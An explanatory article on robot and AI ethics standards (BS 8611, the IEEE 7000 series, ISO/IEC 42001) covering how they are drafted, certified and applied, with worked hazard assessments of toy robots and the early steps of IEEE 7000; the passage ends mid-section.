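# Robot and AI ethics standards: what BS 8611, the IEEE 7000 series and ISO/IEC 42001 require and achieve

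## What kinds of standard these are and what it means to comply

A technical standard is a published set of rules or advice that people in a field have agreed to use. Most standards cover matters such as wiring, screw threads or the strength of machine guards. Since 2016, formal standards bodies have also published standards on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). These bodies follow a set procedure of drafting, comment and consensus ballot. The ethics standards are meant to help organisations find and control harms that ordinary safety engineering tends to leave out, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy or unfair treatment.

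The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) describes it as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in the field. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards arm of an international engineering institute, followed with the IEEE 7000 series, which covers topics from transparency to employee data. In December 2023 two international bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies such as BSI. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC play a similar role for 34 countries, and CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text.

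### How a draft becomes a standard

Volunteers do most of the writing. At ISO and IEC, they are experts whom the national members appoint to a working group. Under the current procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the member that appointed them. A project starts only if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and if four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, commit experts to the work.

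When the working group agrees on a text, the parent committee normally circulates it for comment for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. The next draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. If the committee then makes technical changes, the members vote again on a final draft, with the same thresholds and usually over six weeks.

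ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides what counts as sustained opposition, and even sustained opposition is not a veto.

The public takes part through the national bodies. BSI, for example, issued the draft of its second edition of BS 8611 on 31 October 2022 and published the finished text on 27 March 2023, so comment and revision together took five months. Slovenia's national body held a public enquiry on ISO/IEC 42001 that closed in February 2026, two years after the international text was published.

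At IEEE SA, individuals (or, for some projects, companies and other entities) join a balloting group to vote on a draft, and countries have no vote. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the countable votes for and against must be in favour. A 60-day public review opens with the first ballot. Anyone may buy the draft and comment on it during the review, but commenting does not give them a vote.

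*Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7000* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, lists 43 members in its working group and 77 in its balloting group, with 18 people in both. IEEE also states there that it does not "independently evaluate, test, or verify the accuracy" of the information in its standards. ISO and IEC ballots, like IEEE's, measure agreement, so a committee can approve a standard on AI ethics without any evidence that the organisations following it cause less harm.

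The texts also change slowly compared with AI, whose leading models change every few months. The ISO/IEC committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years, which for ISO/IEC 42001 means by 2028. IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years.

### Types of standard, and the words "shall" and "should"

Winfield and Studley sort technical standards into five types:

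- A specification is an explicit set of requirements for an item, system or service.
- A test method is a procedure that produces a test result.
- A practice is a set of instructions for performing an operation.
- A guideline gives information or options without requiring a particular course of action.
- A definition fixes terminology.

Typically, a product or organisation can conform only to a specification, a test method or a practice. In robot safety, ISO 13482 is a specification for personal care robots, ISO/TR 23482-1 contains test methods to go with it, and ISO 8373 is a vocabulary. BS 8611 is a guideline.

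The letters before the number also matter. "TR" stands for Technical Report, which under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021) must not contain requirements or even recommendations. A robot maker can therefore use the tests in ISO/TR 23482-1 but cannot, strictly speaking, claim conformity to it. A Technical Specification ("TS") may contain requirements. IEEE SA has its own classes: standards contain mandatory requirements, recommended practices present the procedures IEEE prefers, and guides suggest alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. IEEE 7010, on human well-being, is a recommended practice, although people often call the whole 7000 series standards.

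The verbs in a document show what is compulsory. Under ISO/IEC rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion from which no deviation is allowed if the user wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation and "may" a permission. "Must" is used only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws. IEEE SA's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* gives matching definitions, with "shall" for a mandatory requirement and "should" for a course of action that is preferred but not required.

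So provisions with "should" or "may" are guidance, and no auditor can fail an organisation for ignoring them. But Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, warn that judges and contractual partners could still expect a company to have known and followed such guidance.

The ISO and IEC rules contain two further principles that are hard to apply to ethics. One is that every requirement must be verifiable, so the rules ban phrases like "sufficiently strong" as subjective. Yet ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), requires top management to establish an AI policy "appropriate to the purpose of the organization". An auditor can easily check that a policy exists and that staff have received it, but whether it is appropriate is much more a matter of judgement.

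The other principle is that requirements should describe performance where possible. The rules give the example of a table, for which a standard should state the stability and strength required but leave open whether it has four wooden legs. Drafters should also usually prefer tests on the final product to requirements on how it is made. BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 instead mostly address how people design or manage a system, probably partly because there is no agreed test for whether a robot or an AI system is ethical.

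### Who checks whom

Conformity means meeting all the applicable requirements of a standard. The ways to establish it differ in who examines the evidence.

An organisation can make a self-declaration, meaning that it checks its own compliance and announces the result without needing outside review. A customer can also send its own auditors to a supplier, which ISO and IEC call a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the evidence and, if satisfied, can issue a certificate. Certification is that body's written assurance that specified requirements are met.

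The buyer then has to trust the certification body. Through accreditation, a national authority, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, checks that the body is competent to certify. A sponsored listing on a standards shop's page for ISO/IEC 42001 pairs BSI with UKAS, Bureau Veritas with the French authority COFRAC, and DNV with Norway's authority. UKAS assesses BSI's competence as a certifier, not the AI of BSI's clients.

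ISO and IEC write standards but do not issue certificates. BSI does both and sells copies of the documents, so when BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard a "certifiable" framework, that is partly marketing. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, a page from another company that sells certification, describes the accreditation arrangements for this standard as still "being progressively built out". A certificate from a body not accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 may rest on a good audit, but no national authority has checked that the auditor was competent to do it.

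### When a standard is compulsory

All of these standards are voluntary by default. ISO/IEC state that a document does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract that refers to it can. ISO/IEC/IEEE call the use of an IEEE standard "wholly voluntary" and warn that complying with one does not amount to complying with any regulation. Winfield and Studley quote BSI's rulebook, BS 0, as also saying that standards are voluntary, but that third parties can make one "a commercial necessity".

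In practice, there can be strong pressure to follow a voluntary standard. The British wiring standard, BS 7671, is voluntary, but it is the most widely accepted way for an electrician to show compliance with the law. The EU formalises this arrangement through harmonised standards. Complying with one gives a presumption of conformity with the law it supports. The "EN" prefix does not by itself make a standard harmonised.

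Robot ethics has had much less of this pressure. In 2023, Winfield and Studley pointed out that in the UK a personal care robot in a hospital or care home arguably fell under the workplace safety regulator, while the same robot in a private home had no regulatory oversight. Without a regulator, a standard applies only if a buyer asks for it or the manufacturer chooses to use it.

### The standards and their present status

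The table lists the documents by type and by what they apply to. "None known" means the document has requirements a certifier could check, but no accredited certification scheme for it is known.

| Standard | First published | Current edition | Type | Applies to | Can an organisation claim conformity? | Accredited third-party certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | 2016 | 2023 | Guideline | A robot, over its whole life cycle | No | No |
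| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | 2021 (also ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022) | Practice, with requirements | A design project | Yes | None known |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | 2021 | Specification | One property of a system: transparency | Yes | None known |
| IEEE 7002 | 2022 | 2022 | Practice, with requirements | An organisation's data privacy process | Yes | None known |
| IEEE 7003 | 2024 | 2024 | Practice, with requirements | One property of a system: algorithmic bias | Yes | None known |
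| IEEE 7005 | 2021 | 2021 | Specification | An organisation, as an employer holding staff data | Yes | None known |
| IEEE 7007 | 2021 | 2021 | Definition | The concepts used to describe ethical robots | Not usually | No |
| IEEE 7009 | 2024 | 2024 | Specification | One property of a system: fail-safe design | Yes | None known |
| IEEE 7010 | 2020 | 2020 | Practice, recommendations only | A system's effect on human well-being | Not in the sense of meeting requirements | No |
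| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | 2023 (also EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026) | Specification | An organisation | Yes | Yes |

Some of these standards have more than one name. IEEE 7000-2021 and ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 are the same standard, because ISO and IEC adopted the IEEE text through a fast-track procedure. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 has the same text as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, so a company certified against the international version does not hold a certificate for an outdated edition.

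The 2023 edition of BS 8611 replaced the 2016 edition, so an ethical risk assessment that cites the 2016 edition relies on a superseded text. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) lists changes to one table and two clauses, meant to help users identify ethical risks. IEEE can also replace or amend a standard at any time and advises users to check for the latest edition. An unapproved IEEE draft, which has a "P" before its number, cannot support a conformity claim, because IEEE SA requires every draft to state that nobody may use it for conformity purposes.

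### What to ask first

What a company can claim about one of these standards depends on whether it is a guide or a specification. BS 8611 is a guide and sets no requirements, and BSI bars claims of compliance with it. A robot maker can reasonably say that it used the guide, and a buyer can then ask to see the resulting ethical risk assessment. IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 42001 do set requirements, so a buyer can ask which ones the organisation met, who checked them and what evidence they saw.

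ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, not products. ISO/IEC describe it as a way of managing AI risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while selling a system that no outsider has tested for bias. The organisation also sets the boundaries of its own management system. If that system covers only part of a larger group, "organisation" in the standard means only that part, so a certificate for one subsidiary or product team is no evidence about the rest of the company.

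## Finding a robot's ethical hazards with BS 8611

An ethical risk assessment extends a safety risk assessment to ethical hazards. Safety engineers identify a machine's hazards, judge how likely and how serious the harm from each one is, and decide what to change. BS 8611 applies the same procedure to harms such as deception, humiliation and loss of privacy. According to BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, engineers and safety experts developed the guide with academics, ethicists and philosophers.

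### Harm, hazard and risk

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions from the 2016 edition of BS 8611. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is "a potential source of ethical harm". An ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

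Suppose a care robot talks as if it were fond of an elderly woman. The hazard is deception. The harm could be that she feels humiliated when she finds out the robot feels nothing, and the risk is the probability that this happens.

The guide's examples of ethical harm are stress, embarrassment, anxiety, addiction, discomfort, deception, humiliation and being disregarded. It also lists deception and addiction as hazards, and this overlap can change a rating. An assessor who treats deception as a harm in itself has to estimate how likely the robot is to deceive the woman, while one who treats it only as a hazard has to estimate how likely she is to suffer as a result, which could be much less likely.

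Safety standards normally define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. BS 8611 instead refers to the severity of the exposure, so a rare but devastating harm is a low risk on a literal reading. Assessors probably take the severity of the harm into account anyway.

Clause 6 of the 2016 edition recommends that designers assess the perception of harm separately, because people who believe they are in danger feel fear and stress. A near miss with a self-driving vehicle can therefore be an ethical harm even though the vehicle hits nobody.

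### The table of hazards

The core of the guide is a table, four pages long in the 2016 edition, that sorts ethical hazards into four groups.

| Group | Hazards in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; deception, intentional or not; anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as if it were human); privacy and confidentiality; lack of respect for cultural diversity and pluralism; robot addiction; employment |
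| Application | Misuse; unsuitable divergent use; dehumanisation of humans in their relationship with robots; inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot; a self-learning system exceeding its remit |
| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment issues; equality of access; learning by robots with some behavioural autonomy; informed consent |
| Environmental | Environmental awareness (robots and appliances); environmental awareness (operations and applications) |

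Winfield and colleagues count 20 hazards and risks. There are only 19 headings above, so they probably count one heading as two.

For each hazard the table has five columns. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a review in the engineering trade press, reproduces one row in full:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ethical hazard | Inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot |
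| Ethical risk | Malign or inadequate human control |
| Mitigation | Model of appropriate human control |
| Comment | The robot should reach a safe state with respect to its other tasks |
| Verification/validation | Software verification; expert guidance |

This row would apply, for example, to a hospital delivery robot that takes orders from anyone who speaks to it. The designer learns that the robot needs some model of who may control it, and that software tests and expert advice are ways to check the result. The designer still has to decide whether a visitor may stop the robot and whether a nurse may send it to another ward.

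The table has no column for the level of risk. Assessors who want to rank hazards as high, medium or low have to add their own scale.

### From a hazard to a design change

Under Clause 4 of the 2016 edition, designers should review the hazards with the people and animals the robot is likely to affect. They should then consider different situations in which people could encounter the robot, including unauthorised use, foreseeable misuse, and the psychological effects of a failure in the control system. They may analyse the resulting risks in words, in numbers or both.

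Robots that learn need extra attention, because units that were identical when they left the factory may later behave differently. The guide sorts learning into three classes (environmental, performance enhancement and strategy) and recommends that designers and operators have a way to identify the changes in each robot.

BS 8611 uses two tests to decide whether a risk is acceptable. First, the risks from identified hazards should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British safety law means that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Second, as a general principle, a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action.

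The tests can give different results. A companion robot that watches for falls needs some kind of sensor, and its maker may have done everything practicable to protect the recordings. A human visitor who keeps the same person company records nothing, so the robot passes the first test but arguably fails the comparison with a human. For some robots that comparison hardly works, because no human performs the same action. For medical robots, the guide adds that designers should weigh the risks against the benefits to patients, but it gives little help with how.

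Designers should first try to reduce a risk through inherently ethical design, and use safeguards where that is not practicable. For example, the designer of a toy would first consider leaving out the camera, and would encrypt its video if the toy needs one. A separate clause on warnings and manuals reminds designers that some people near a robot will be unable to read a warning or hear an alarm.

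The designers then have to check whether the measures worked. To verify a robot is to check that it does what its specification requires, and to validate it is to check that it does what its users expect. The 2016 edition suggests six methods:

- user validation
- software verification
- expert guidance
- economic and social assessment
- legal assessment
- compliance tests

Software verification can give a definite answer only if the specification is precise. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that a precise ethical specification may be difficult to obtain, and that validation could well give different results with different users. For example, a team can prove that a toy deletes every recording within a minute, but cannot prove in the same way that the toy respects a child's dignity.

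The guide also discusses an independent "ethical verification system" that monitors the robot's actions while the robot is running. A robot could have several of these systems, such as one for privacy and one for environmental effects, but its designers would then have to decide what happens when the systems conflict.

### What the 2023 edition changed

BSI revised BS 8611 because new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical hazards, according to its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. The revision changed the hazard table (Table 1), the ethical guidelines (Clause 5) and the material on verification and validation (Clause 7). BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) also mentions editorial corrections and renumbering throughout, so a clause number from the 2016 edition may not match the current text.

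The definitions, which were in Clause 3, very probably survive in the 2023 edition, perhaps with small changes of wording. BSI's public description does not reproduce them, but BSI does not list Clause 3 among the updated clauses, and later users of the guide still work with the same ideas. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) cites the 2023 edition for the point that the mere perception of a hazard such as bias can be an ethical harm. Rainer's website, *Stories and Computing*, describes ethical hazards as potential sources of ethical harm. Readers who need to quote the definitions can check them in the 74-page tracked-changes version, listed in Standards New Zealand's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) at NZ$691 before tax. BSI charges £232 for the ordinary edition.

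*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public clue to the new hazard table. It reports workshops on assistive robots, matches the hazards that participants found to the 2023 edition, and marks those the edition does not contain. Deception, loss of trust, robot addiction and lack of respect for cultural diversity remain in the 2023 edition. "Loss of human autonomy" and "loss of human control" are also unmarked, but neither was a heading in 2016, so BSI probably added them in the revision.

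Menon and Rainer also list inappropriate trust in the robot among the hazards of the 2023 edition, whereas the 2016 row was about a robot trusting a human. The difference may be another revision or a loose paraphrase.

In its proposal, BSI said that ethical hazards include psychological, social and environmental ones, but the published scope mentions only the first two. The environmental rows may still be in the table, but a team that relies on them should check the current version. BSI also warned in the proposal that the suggested mitigations might not be enough in every scenario. That is still good advice, though the published scope omits it.

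### RoboTed, a fictional toy

*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applies the method to an imaginary robot teddy bear, and Winfield and colleagues returned to the example in 2022. The bear has cameras for eyes, a WiFi connection, a cloud-based chatbot, and motors that let it crawl. It recognises its owner, tells stories and sings. Its child-minding function lets parents listen, watch and speak remotely.

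The assessors found 13 hazards and sorted them into four groups they devised themselves. They gave each hazard a level and rated four of the hazards high.

| Hazard | Level | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | |
| Tripping over the robot | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheating | Medium | Use lower-risk rechargeable batteries |
| **Psychological** | | |
| Addiction | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
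| Deception of the child | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | High | Signal when child-minding is on, and use the parents' own voices |
| Over-trust by the parents | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Uncanny Valley (fear of a nearly lifelike robot) | Low | Use a cartoon voice and test early with children |
| **Privacy and security** | | |
| Weak security | High | Use strong encryption and good password protection |
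| Theft of personal data | Medium | Delete personal data immediately after use, in a way an auditor can check |
| Lack of transparency | High | Build in a secure local data logger |
| **Environmental** | | |
| Unsustainable materials | Medium | Use sustainable materials and avoid plastics |
| Unrepairability | Medium | Make parts replaceable, especially the battery |
| Unrecyclability | Medium | Make parts and materials easy to recycle |

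The child may over-trust the bear because she is confused about who is listening. She might tell it a secret while her parents are watching through it. Or, when they are not listening, she might tell it something she wants them to hear but is too embarrassed to say to their faces. The assessors suggest making the mode obvious, for instance by using the synthetic voice only when the robot acts on its own.

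They went further for over-trust by the parents, judging that "the risk and its consequences are so great" that the designers should remove the child-minding function. This is probably the best argument for doing the exercise early. A team that only looked for ways to make child-minding safer might have added notifications and passwords and kept the function. Dropping a feature from a specification is also much cheaper than dropping it from a finished product.

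The assessment leaves some questions about its proposals unresolved. Removing the child-minding function would make the notification unnecessary, because the child could no longer confuse the two modes. The proposals on privacy and transparency could also conflict. Personal data sent to the cloud should be deleted immediately after use, but the logger should keep the last few hours of the robot's actions and responses so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Those logs could well contain what a child said, and even if they are stored only inside the toy, which helps, someone still has to decide who may read them.

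The assessors also do not rate the hazards again after the proposed changes, so a reader cannot tell whether the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They leave out the guide's verification column too, which makes RoboTed a much better example of how to find hazards than of how to show that a design has dealt with them.

### Purrble, a toy on sale

Because RoboTed does not exist and nobody could watch a child play with it, Winfield and colleagues also assessed Purrble, a plush animal sold to help children regulate their emotions. Its heartbeat-like vibration is fast when the toy is "anxious" and slows down when a child strokes it. The software is a simple counter that adds one point for a touch on the back and subtracts 20 when the toy is turned upside down. Purrble has no network connection and collects no data.

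Its developer, Sproutel, told the assessors that the toy met international toy safety standards, so they left out ordinary toy hazards such as choking and looked only at those specific to robot toys. They found 12 and rated three low and seven medium. The other two did not get a single rating.

One of these was over-reliance, where a family uses the toy as a quick fix and doesn't address a deeper problem. The assessors rated it "low/medium" because the risk was low while the toy was new but could rise as more people bought it. The other was disturbance of relationships at home, which they rated "low/medium/high". The effect could differ greatly between families, for example if a child is fostered or has lived through trauma. The assessors left fuller analysis of this hazard to others.

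A rating that covers the whole scale doesn't help a designer set priorities. Giving one may still be more honest than choosing "medium", because it shows that the assessors couldn't judge without knowing the family.

In the over-reliance rating, the assessors seem to have mixed the risk to each user with the total harm across all users. A child who depends on the toy is no safer when few other children own one, so a company should rate the two separately.

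The exercise did produce useful findings. The fur was not washable, although siblings or classmates were likely to share the toy. Purrble is meant to calm children, but a child who came to depend on it could become more anxious when its battery ran out. The assessors suggested removable fur and a battery indicator, but they do not report that Sproutel made any changes as a result. They were not entirely independent, since two of them, Petr Slovak and Nikki Theofanopoulou, had earlier published the research behind the toy.

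### Why two teams could reach different results

The definition of ethical harm excludes almost nothing. It covers even a sad bedtime story, which is likely to compromise a child's psychological well-being for an evening. BS 8611 sets no minimum size for an effect to count as harm, so each team has to set its own.

Some effects are also both good and bad. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, found some aspects too ambiguous to classify as either a hazard or an opportunity. A robot may make an elderly person less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, which is a serious problem when the robot breaks down. A team that fills in a table of hazards will record the dependence on technology but may well miss that the person now relies less on others.

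The ratings are a bigger problem. Winfield and colleagues call the assessment "a subjective process" and acknowledge that no agreed measures exist for over-trust, the Uncanny Valley or a child's excessive dependence on a toy. How much harm a robot does also depends on a person's culture and personality.

It is unclear what the levels measure. Winfield and Winkle describe the level as the likelihood that the risk occurs, but the assessors removed RoboTed's child-minding function partly because the consequences would be so serious. Another team that considered only likelihood could rate the same toy differently.

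The 2020 and 2022 assessments of RoboTed give identical ratings, but the first paper's two authors also worked on the second, so the match is not evidence of reliability. Neither paper reports a proper test, in which separate teams would rate the same robot without seeing each other's answers. Until someone runs one, comparing the number of "high" ratings in two companies' assessments makes little sense.

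The hazards a team finds also depend on who is in it. Winfield and colleagues list five RoboTed hazards that were not in the 2016 table: the Uncanny Valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. Weak security and lack of transparency were two of the four hazards they rated high, and a team that used only the table could have missed both. The 2023 edition may have added lack of transparency, since *Stories and Computing* names it as a BS 8611 hazard. The Purrble assessors credit their experience in fields such as psychology and ethics for finding the less direct hazards, such as friction between siblings that leads to bullying.

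### Does the subjectivity matter?

Winfield and colleagues call the hazards in BS 8611 "an excellent starting point" and say that an assessment succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. In Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020), Winfield quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor and her colleagues on the "skill of moral imagination", the ability to see how a project might easily fail ethically. Winfield and colleagues also expect the team to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life. The team should take an early in-house version of the assessment to users during trials, and psychologists or social scientists should help ask the right questions and interpret the answers.

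Ordinary safety analysis also depends on imagination, and it isn't generally considered worthless for that reason. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that would hold patients in position for breast X-rays. One of their methods was SHARD, an established technique in which analysts apply guide words such as "early", "late" and "omission" to each step. They write that its effectiveness depends on the analysts' ability to think creatively with those words.

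The comparison is fair for finding hazards, but much weaker for rating them. The mammography team could put a 50 kg mannequin with force sensors in the robot's arms and work out that each arm had to support 8 to 14 kg. Nobody has a comparable instrument to measure how much a child trusts a bear. Menon and Rainer add that there is no established method for identifying ethical hazards, as there is for safety hazards, and that no law requires a company to show it has dealt with them. In their view, companies that look for ethical hazards at all usually do so ad hoc, and the result depends mainly on the team.

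Menon and colleagues point out that the 2023 edition lists hazards without describing a process for finding them. They tried to make the search more systematic with EHAZOP, a method that uses guide words from safety engineering to generate "what if?" questions about a robot's functions. For a robot that detects loneliness and offers a video call, a team might ask what happens if it makes the offer earlier or more often than the user expects.

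Five university researchers tried the method in one workshop and 13 school students in another. They found three hazards that are not in the 2023 edition. One is "erosion of confidence", where the robot's constant prompts make users doubt their feelings. Another is "cultural flattening", where users lose touch with their own culture because the prompts assume a different one. The third is a "lack of associative control", where a robot that offers company only as a cure for a bad mood may change what socialising means to the user.

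Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the guide words. In *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), most participants were less sure they would have missed the simpler hazards. Using the guide word "more", they found seven hazards for the loneliness function, and a majority thought they could have found four of these without the method.

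The workshops relied on small groups judging their own performance, with no comparison group. The students said they would have missed hazards such as dehumanisation and lack of privacy, but BS 8611 already covers both, so giving them the table might have worked as well. Still, the workshops support the view that the table is incomplete and that it helps to involve different people. The students noticed the hazard of disrespect for other cultures faster than the researchers did.

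A company that uses BS 8611 should therefore treat the table as a minimum list and add hazards with the help of users and outside experts. It should also give a reason for each rating, because a reader can learn more from the reasons than from the ratings.

### Compliance claims and AI without a body

The foreword to the 2016 edition bars claims of compliance, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. The 2023 edition is still a guide, so the bar almost certainly still applies. A seller who advertises a robot as "BS 8611 compliant" has either misunderstood the guide or hopes to mislead the buyer.

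The lack of a certificate also makes it hard to count who uses the guide, but a buyer can still judge a single assessment by its contents. It should name the people who took part and the users they consulted, include hazards that are not in Table 1, and give the level of risk before and after each change. It should also show how the team checked that the changes worked and when it last reviewed the whole assessment. An assessment that only repeats the headings of Table 1 and rates each one "medium" gives the buyer little useful evidence.

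According to its foreword, the 2016 edition also does not cover "non-embodied autonomous systems", meaning AI without a physical body. The 2023 edition does not seem to cover them either, since its scope refers throughout to robots, with industrial, personal care, service and medical robots as examples. BSI says the 2023 edition is intended primarily for designers and managers.

BS 8611 covers RoboTed's chatbot because it speaks through a bear, but not the same chatbot on a phone, although a child could just as easily come to believe that it had feelings for her. The phone chatbot's developer can still use the hazard table, and would probably find most of the societal group relevant. For a standard written to include such systems, the developer would need something like ISO/IEC 42001, which deals with harm through an AI system impact assessment.

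## Turning values into design requirements with IEEE 7000

BS 8611 gives designers a table of hazards to start from. Under IEEE 7000, a team instead starts by describing the system it wants to build and asking the people it will affect about their hopes and fears. The team then ranks the values behind their answers and turns them into requirements that engineers can work with. The standard applies to any product or service, so it covers the phone chatbot that BS 8611 leaves out. Teams use it to look for the good a system could do as well as the harm.

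ISO/IEC/IEEE divide the work into five processes, each with its own clause:

1. Concept of operations and context exploration (Clause 7)
2. Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation (Clause 8)
3. Ethical requirements definition (Clause 9)
4. Ethical risk-based design (Clause 10)
5. Transparency management (Clause 11)

The fifth process runs alongside the other four. The standard mainly covers the stages before launch, when a team can still change its plans easily.

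Users of the standard call its method value-based engineering. The method is largely the work of Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems at WU Vienna. She writes in IEEE's Technology and Society magazine that the working group started from her textbook in 2016 and that she wrote the first draft in 2017. She was the group's vice-chair until 2021, when the standard passed its ballot with 93% approval. She and her doctoral students have also written much of the published research on the method, so there is little independent evidence about how well it works.

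### Terms and roles

Engineers can easily confuse the standard's three terms for values. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains them using a fashion retailer's app that tracks where elderly customers are in the shop.

- A core value is a value that is central for a particular system. In the app it is helpfulness.
- A value quality is a way in which the core value can show itself, or something that undermines it. One quality of helpfulness is quick access to sales staff. The standard's own term is "value demonstrator".
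- A value disposition is a feature of the system that helps a value to appear or gets in its way. In the app it is a big green button that calls a member of staff to the customer.

Engineers can build only the disposition. If the shop has too few staff to answer the calls, customers will not find the button helpful.

How the terms apply also depends on the system. Security can be a core value in one product and a quality of privacy in another. Even specialists use the terms differently. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023), a study of military AI, uses "value demonstrator" for a disposition, although Hofstetter works as a Value Lead.

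Value Leads guide a project team through the five processes. They need to know some moral philosophy, some law and enough engineering to talk to developers. The standard warns that a Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers and engineers share the responsibility. Hofstetter and Verbovszky add that Value Leads should keep their own opinions out of the work. This is hard to do fully, because Value Leads name the values in people's remarks and judge which are core.

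### Describing the system and its context

The team first writes a concept of operations, a broad outline of what the system will do, who will use it and how data will move through it. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, describe this step at a start-up planning a telemedicine platform. Their article predates the final standard, so some details may differ.

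Patients would talk to a general practitioner by video, and the practitioner would refer them to a specialist from a database of doctors recommended by their peers. The start-up planned to use another company's video service and to store health records in the cloud. If hackers broke into the cloud, patients would blame the platform, so the analysis has to include these partners. That is difficult because ordinary cloud providers give customers little influence over how they operate.

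The team then lists the stakeholders, even those who will never use the system. The telemedicine list had 20 entries, including students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors whose reputation was not yet good enough for a high rating.

The list of stakeholders depends on where people will use the system. Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine an uncrewed anti-aircraft tank operated by AI. If it is only a demonstrator, it may concern only auditors, procurement officials and researchers, but sending it to Ukraine would also affect soldiers, civilians and the opposing government.

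### Three questions and a ranking

To find the values at stake, the team and a wider group of stakeholders answer three questions, each drawn from a theory of ethics:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics is about character. How would the system change the character of the people it affects in the long term?
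- Duty ethics is about principles that people should follow whatever the consequences. Which personal principles does the system affect that the team considers important enough to preserve in society?

Because all three theories are Western, the standard also encourages a fourth question, based on the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system.

The telemedicine start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The stakeholder representatives listed 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas. The question about character produced the most original ones, such as the idea that doctors who rate each other could become greedy and dishonest.

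One representative wondered whether patients would lie on a video call "just to get a quick sick note", and whether the platform encouraged such a lack of accountability. The representative named accountability, but the Value Lead had to infer the other value, honesty. Sorting all 467 effects took several days and produced 14 groups, each with a core value and its qualities. The researchers chose the core values by counting how often each value came up. They warn that this can hide a more important value that few people mention, so a Value Lead should not rely on the count alone.

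Spiekermann and Winkler also want Value Leads to keep teams away from ready-made lists of principles at this stage. Their 2022 article reports that students who had read such a list named privacy as the main ethical challenge of the retailer's app. Other students, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to elderly customers, named helpfulness. The visit, rather than the list, could explain this difference. The standard has an annex of "typical ethical values", which a team would do well to save for a later check.

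Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The standard gives seven criteria for the ranking:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation does not use people merely as a means to an end.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their own principles.
- It respects its own published ethical principles, if it has any.
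- It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

In the 2020 version of the method, the team also has to consider at this point whether to drop the product on ethical grounds.

### From a remark to a testable requirement

Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely. They may ask a company not to sell their data but not think to ask for a copy of it. In the third process, the team therefore uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps. For privacy in Europe, it would add qualities from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as the right to move data to another provider. It then writes at least one ethical value requirement for each quality, which is an organisational or technical requirement derived from a value that matters to stakeholders.

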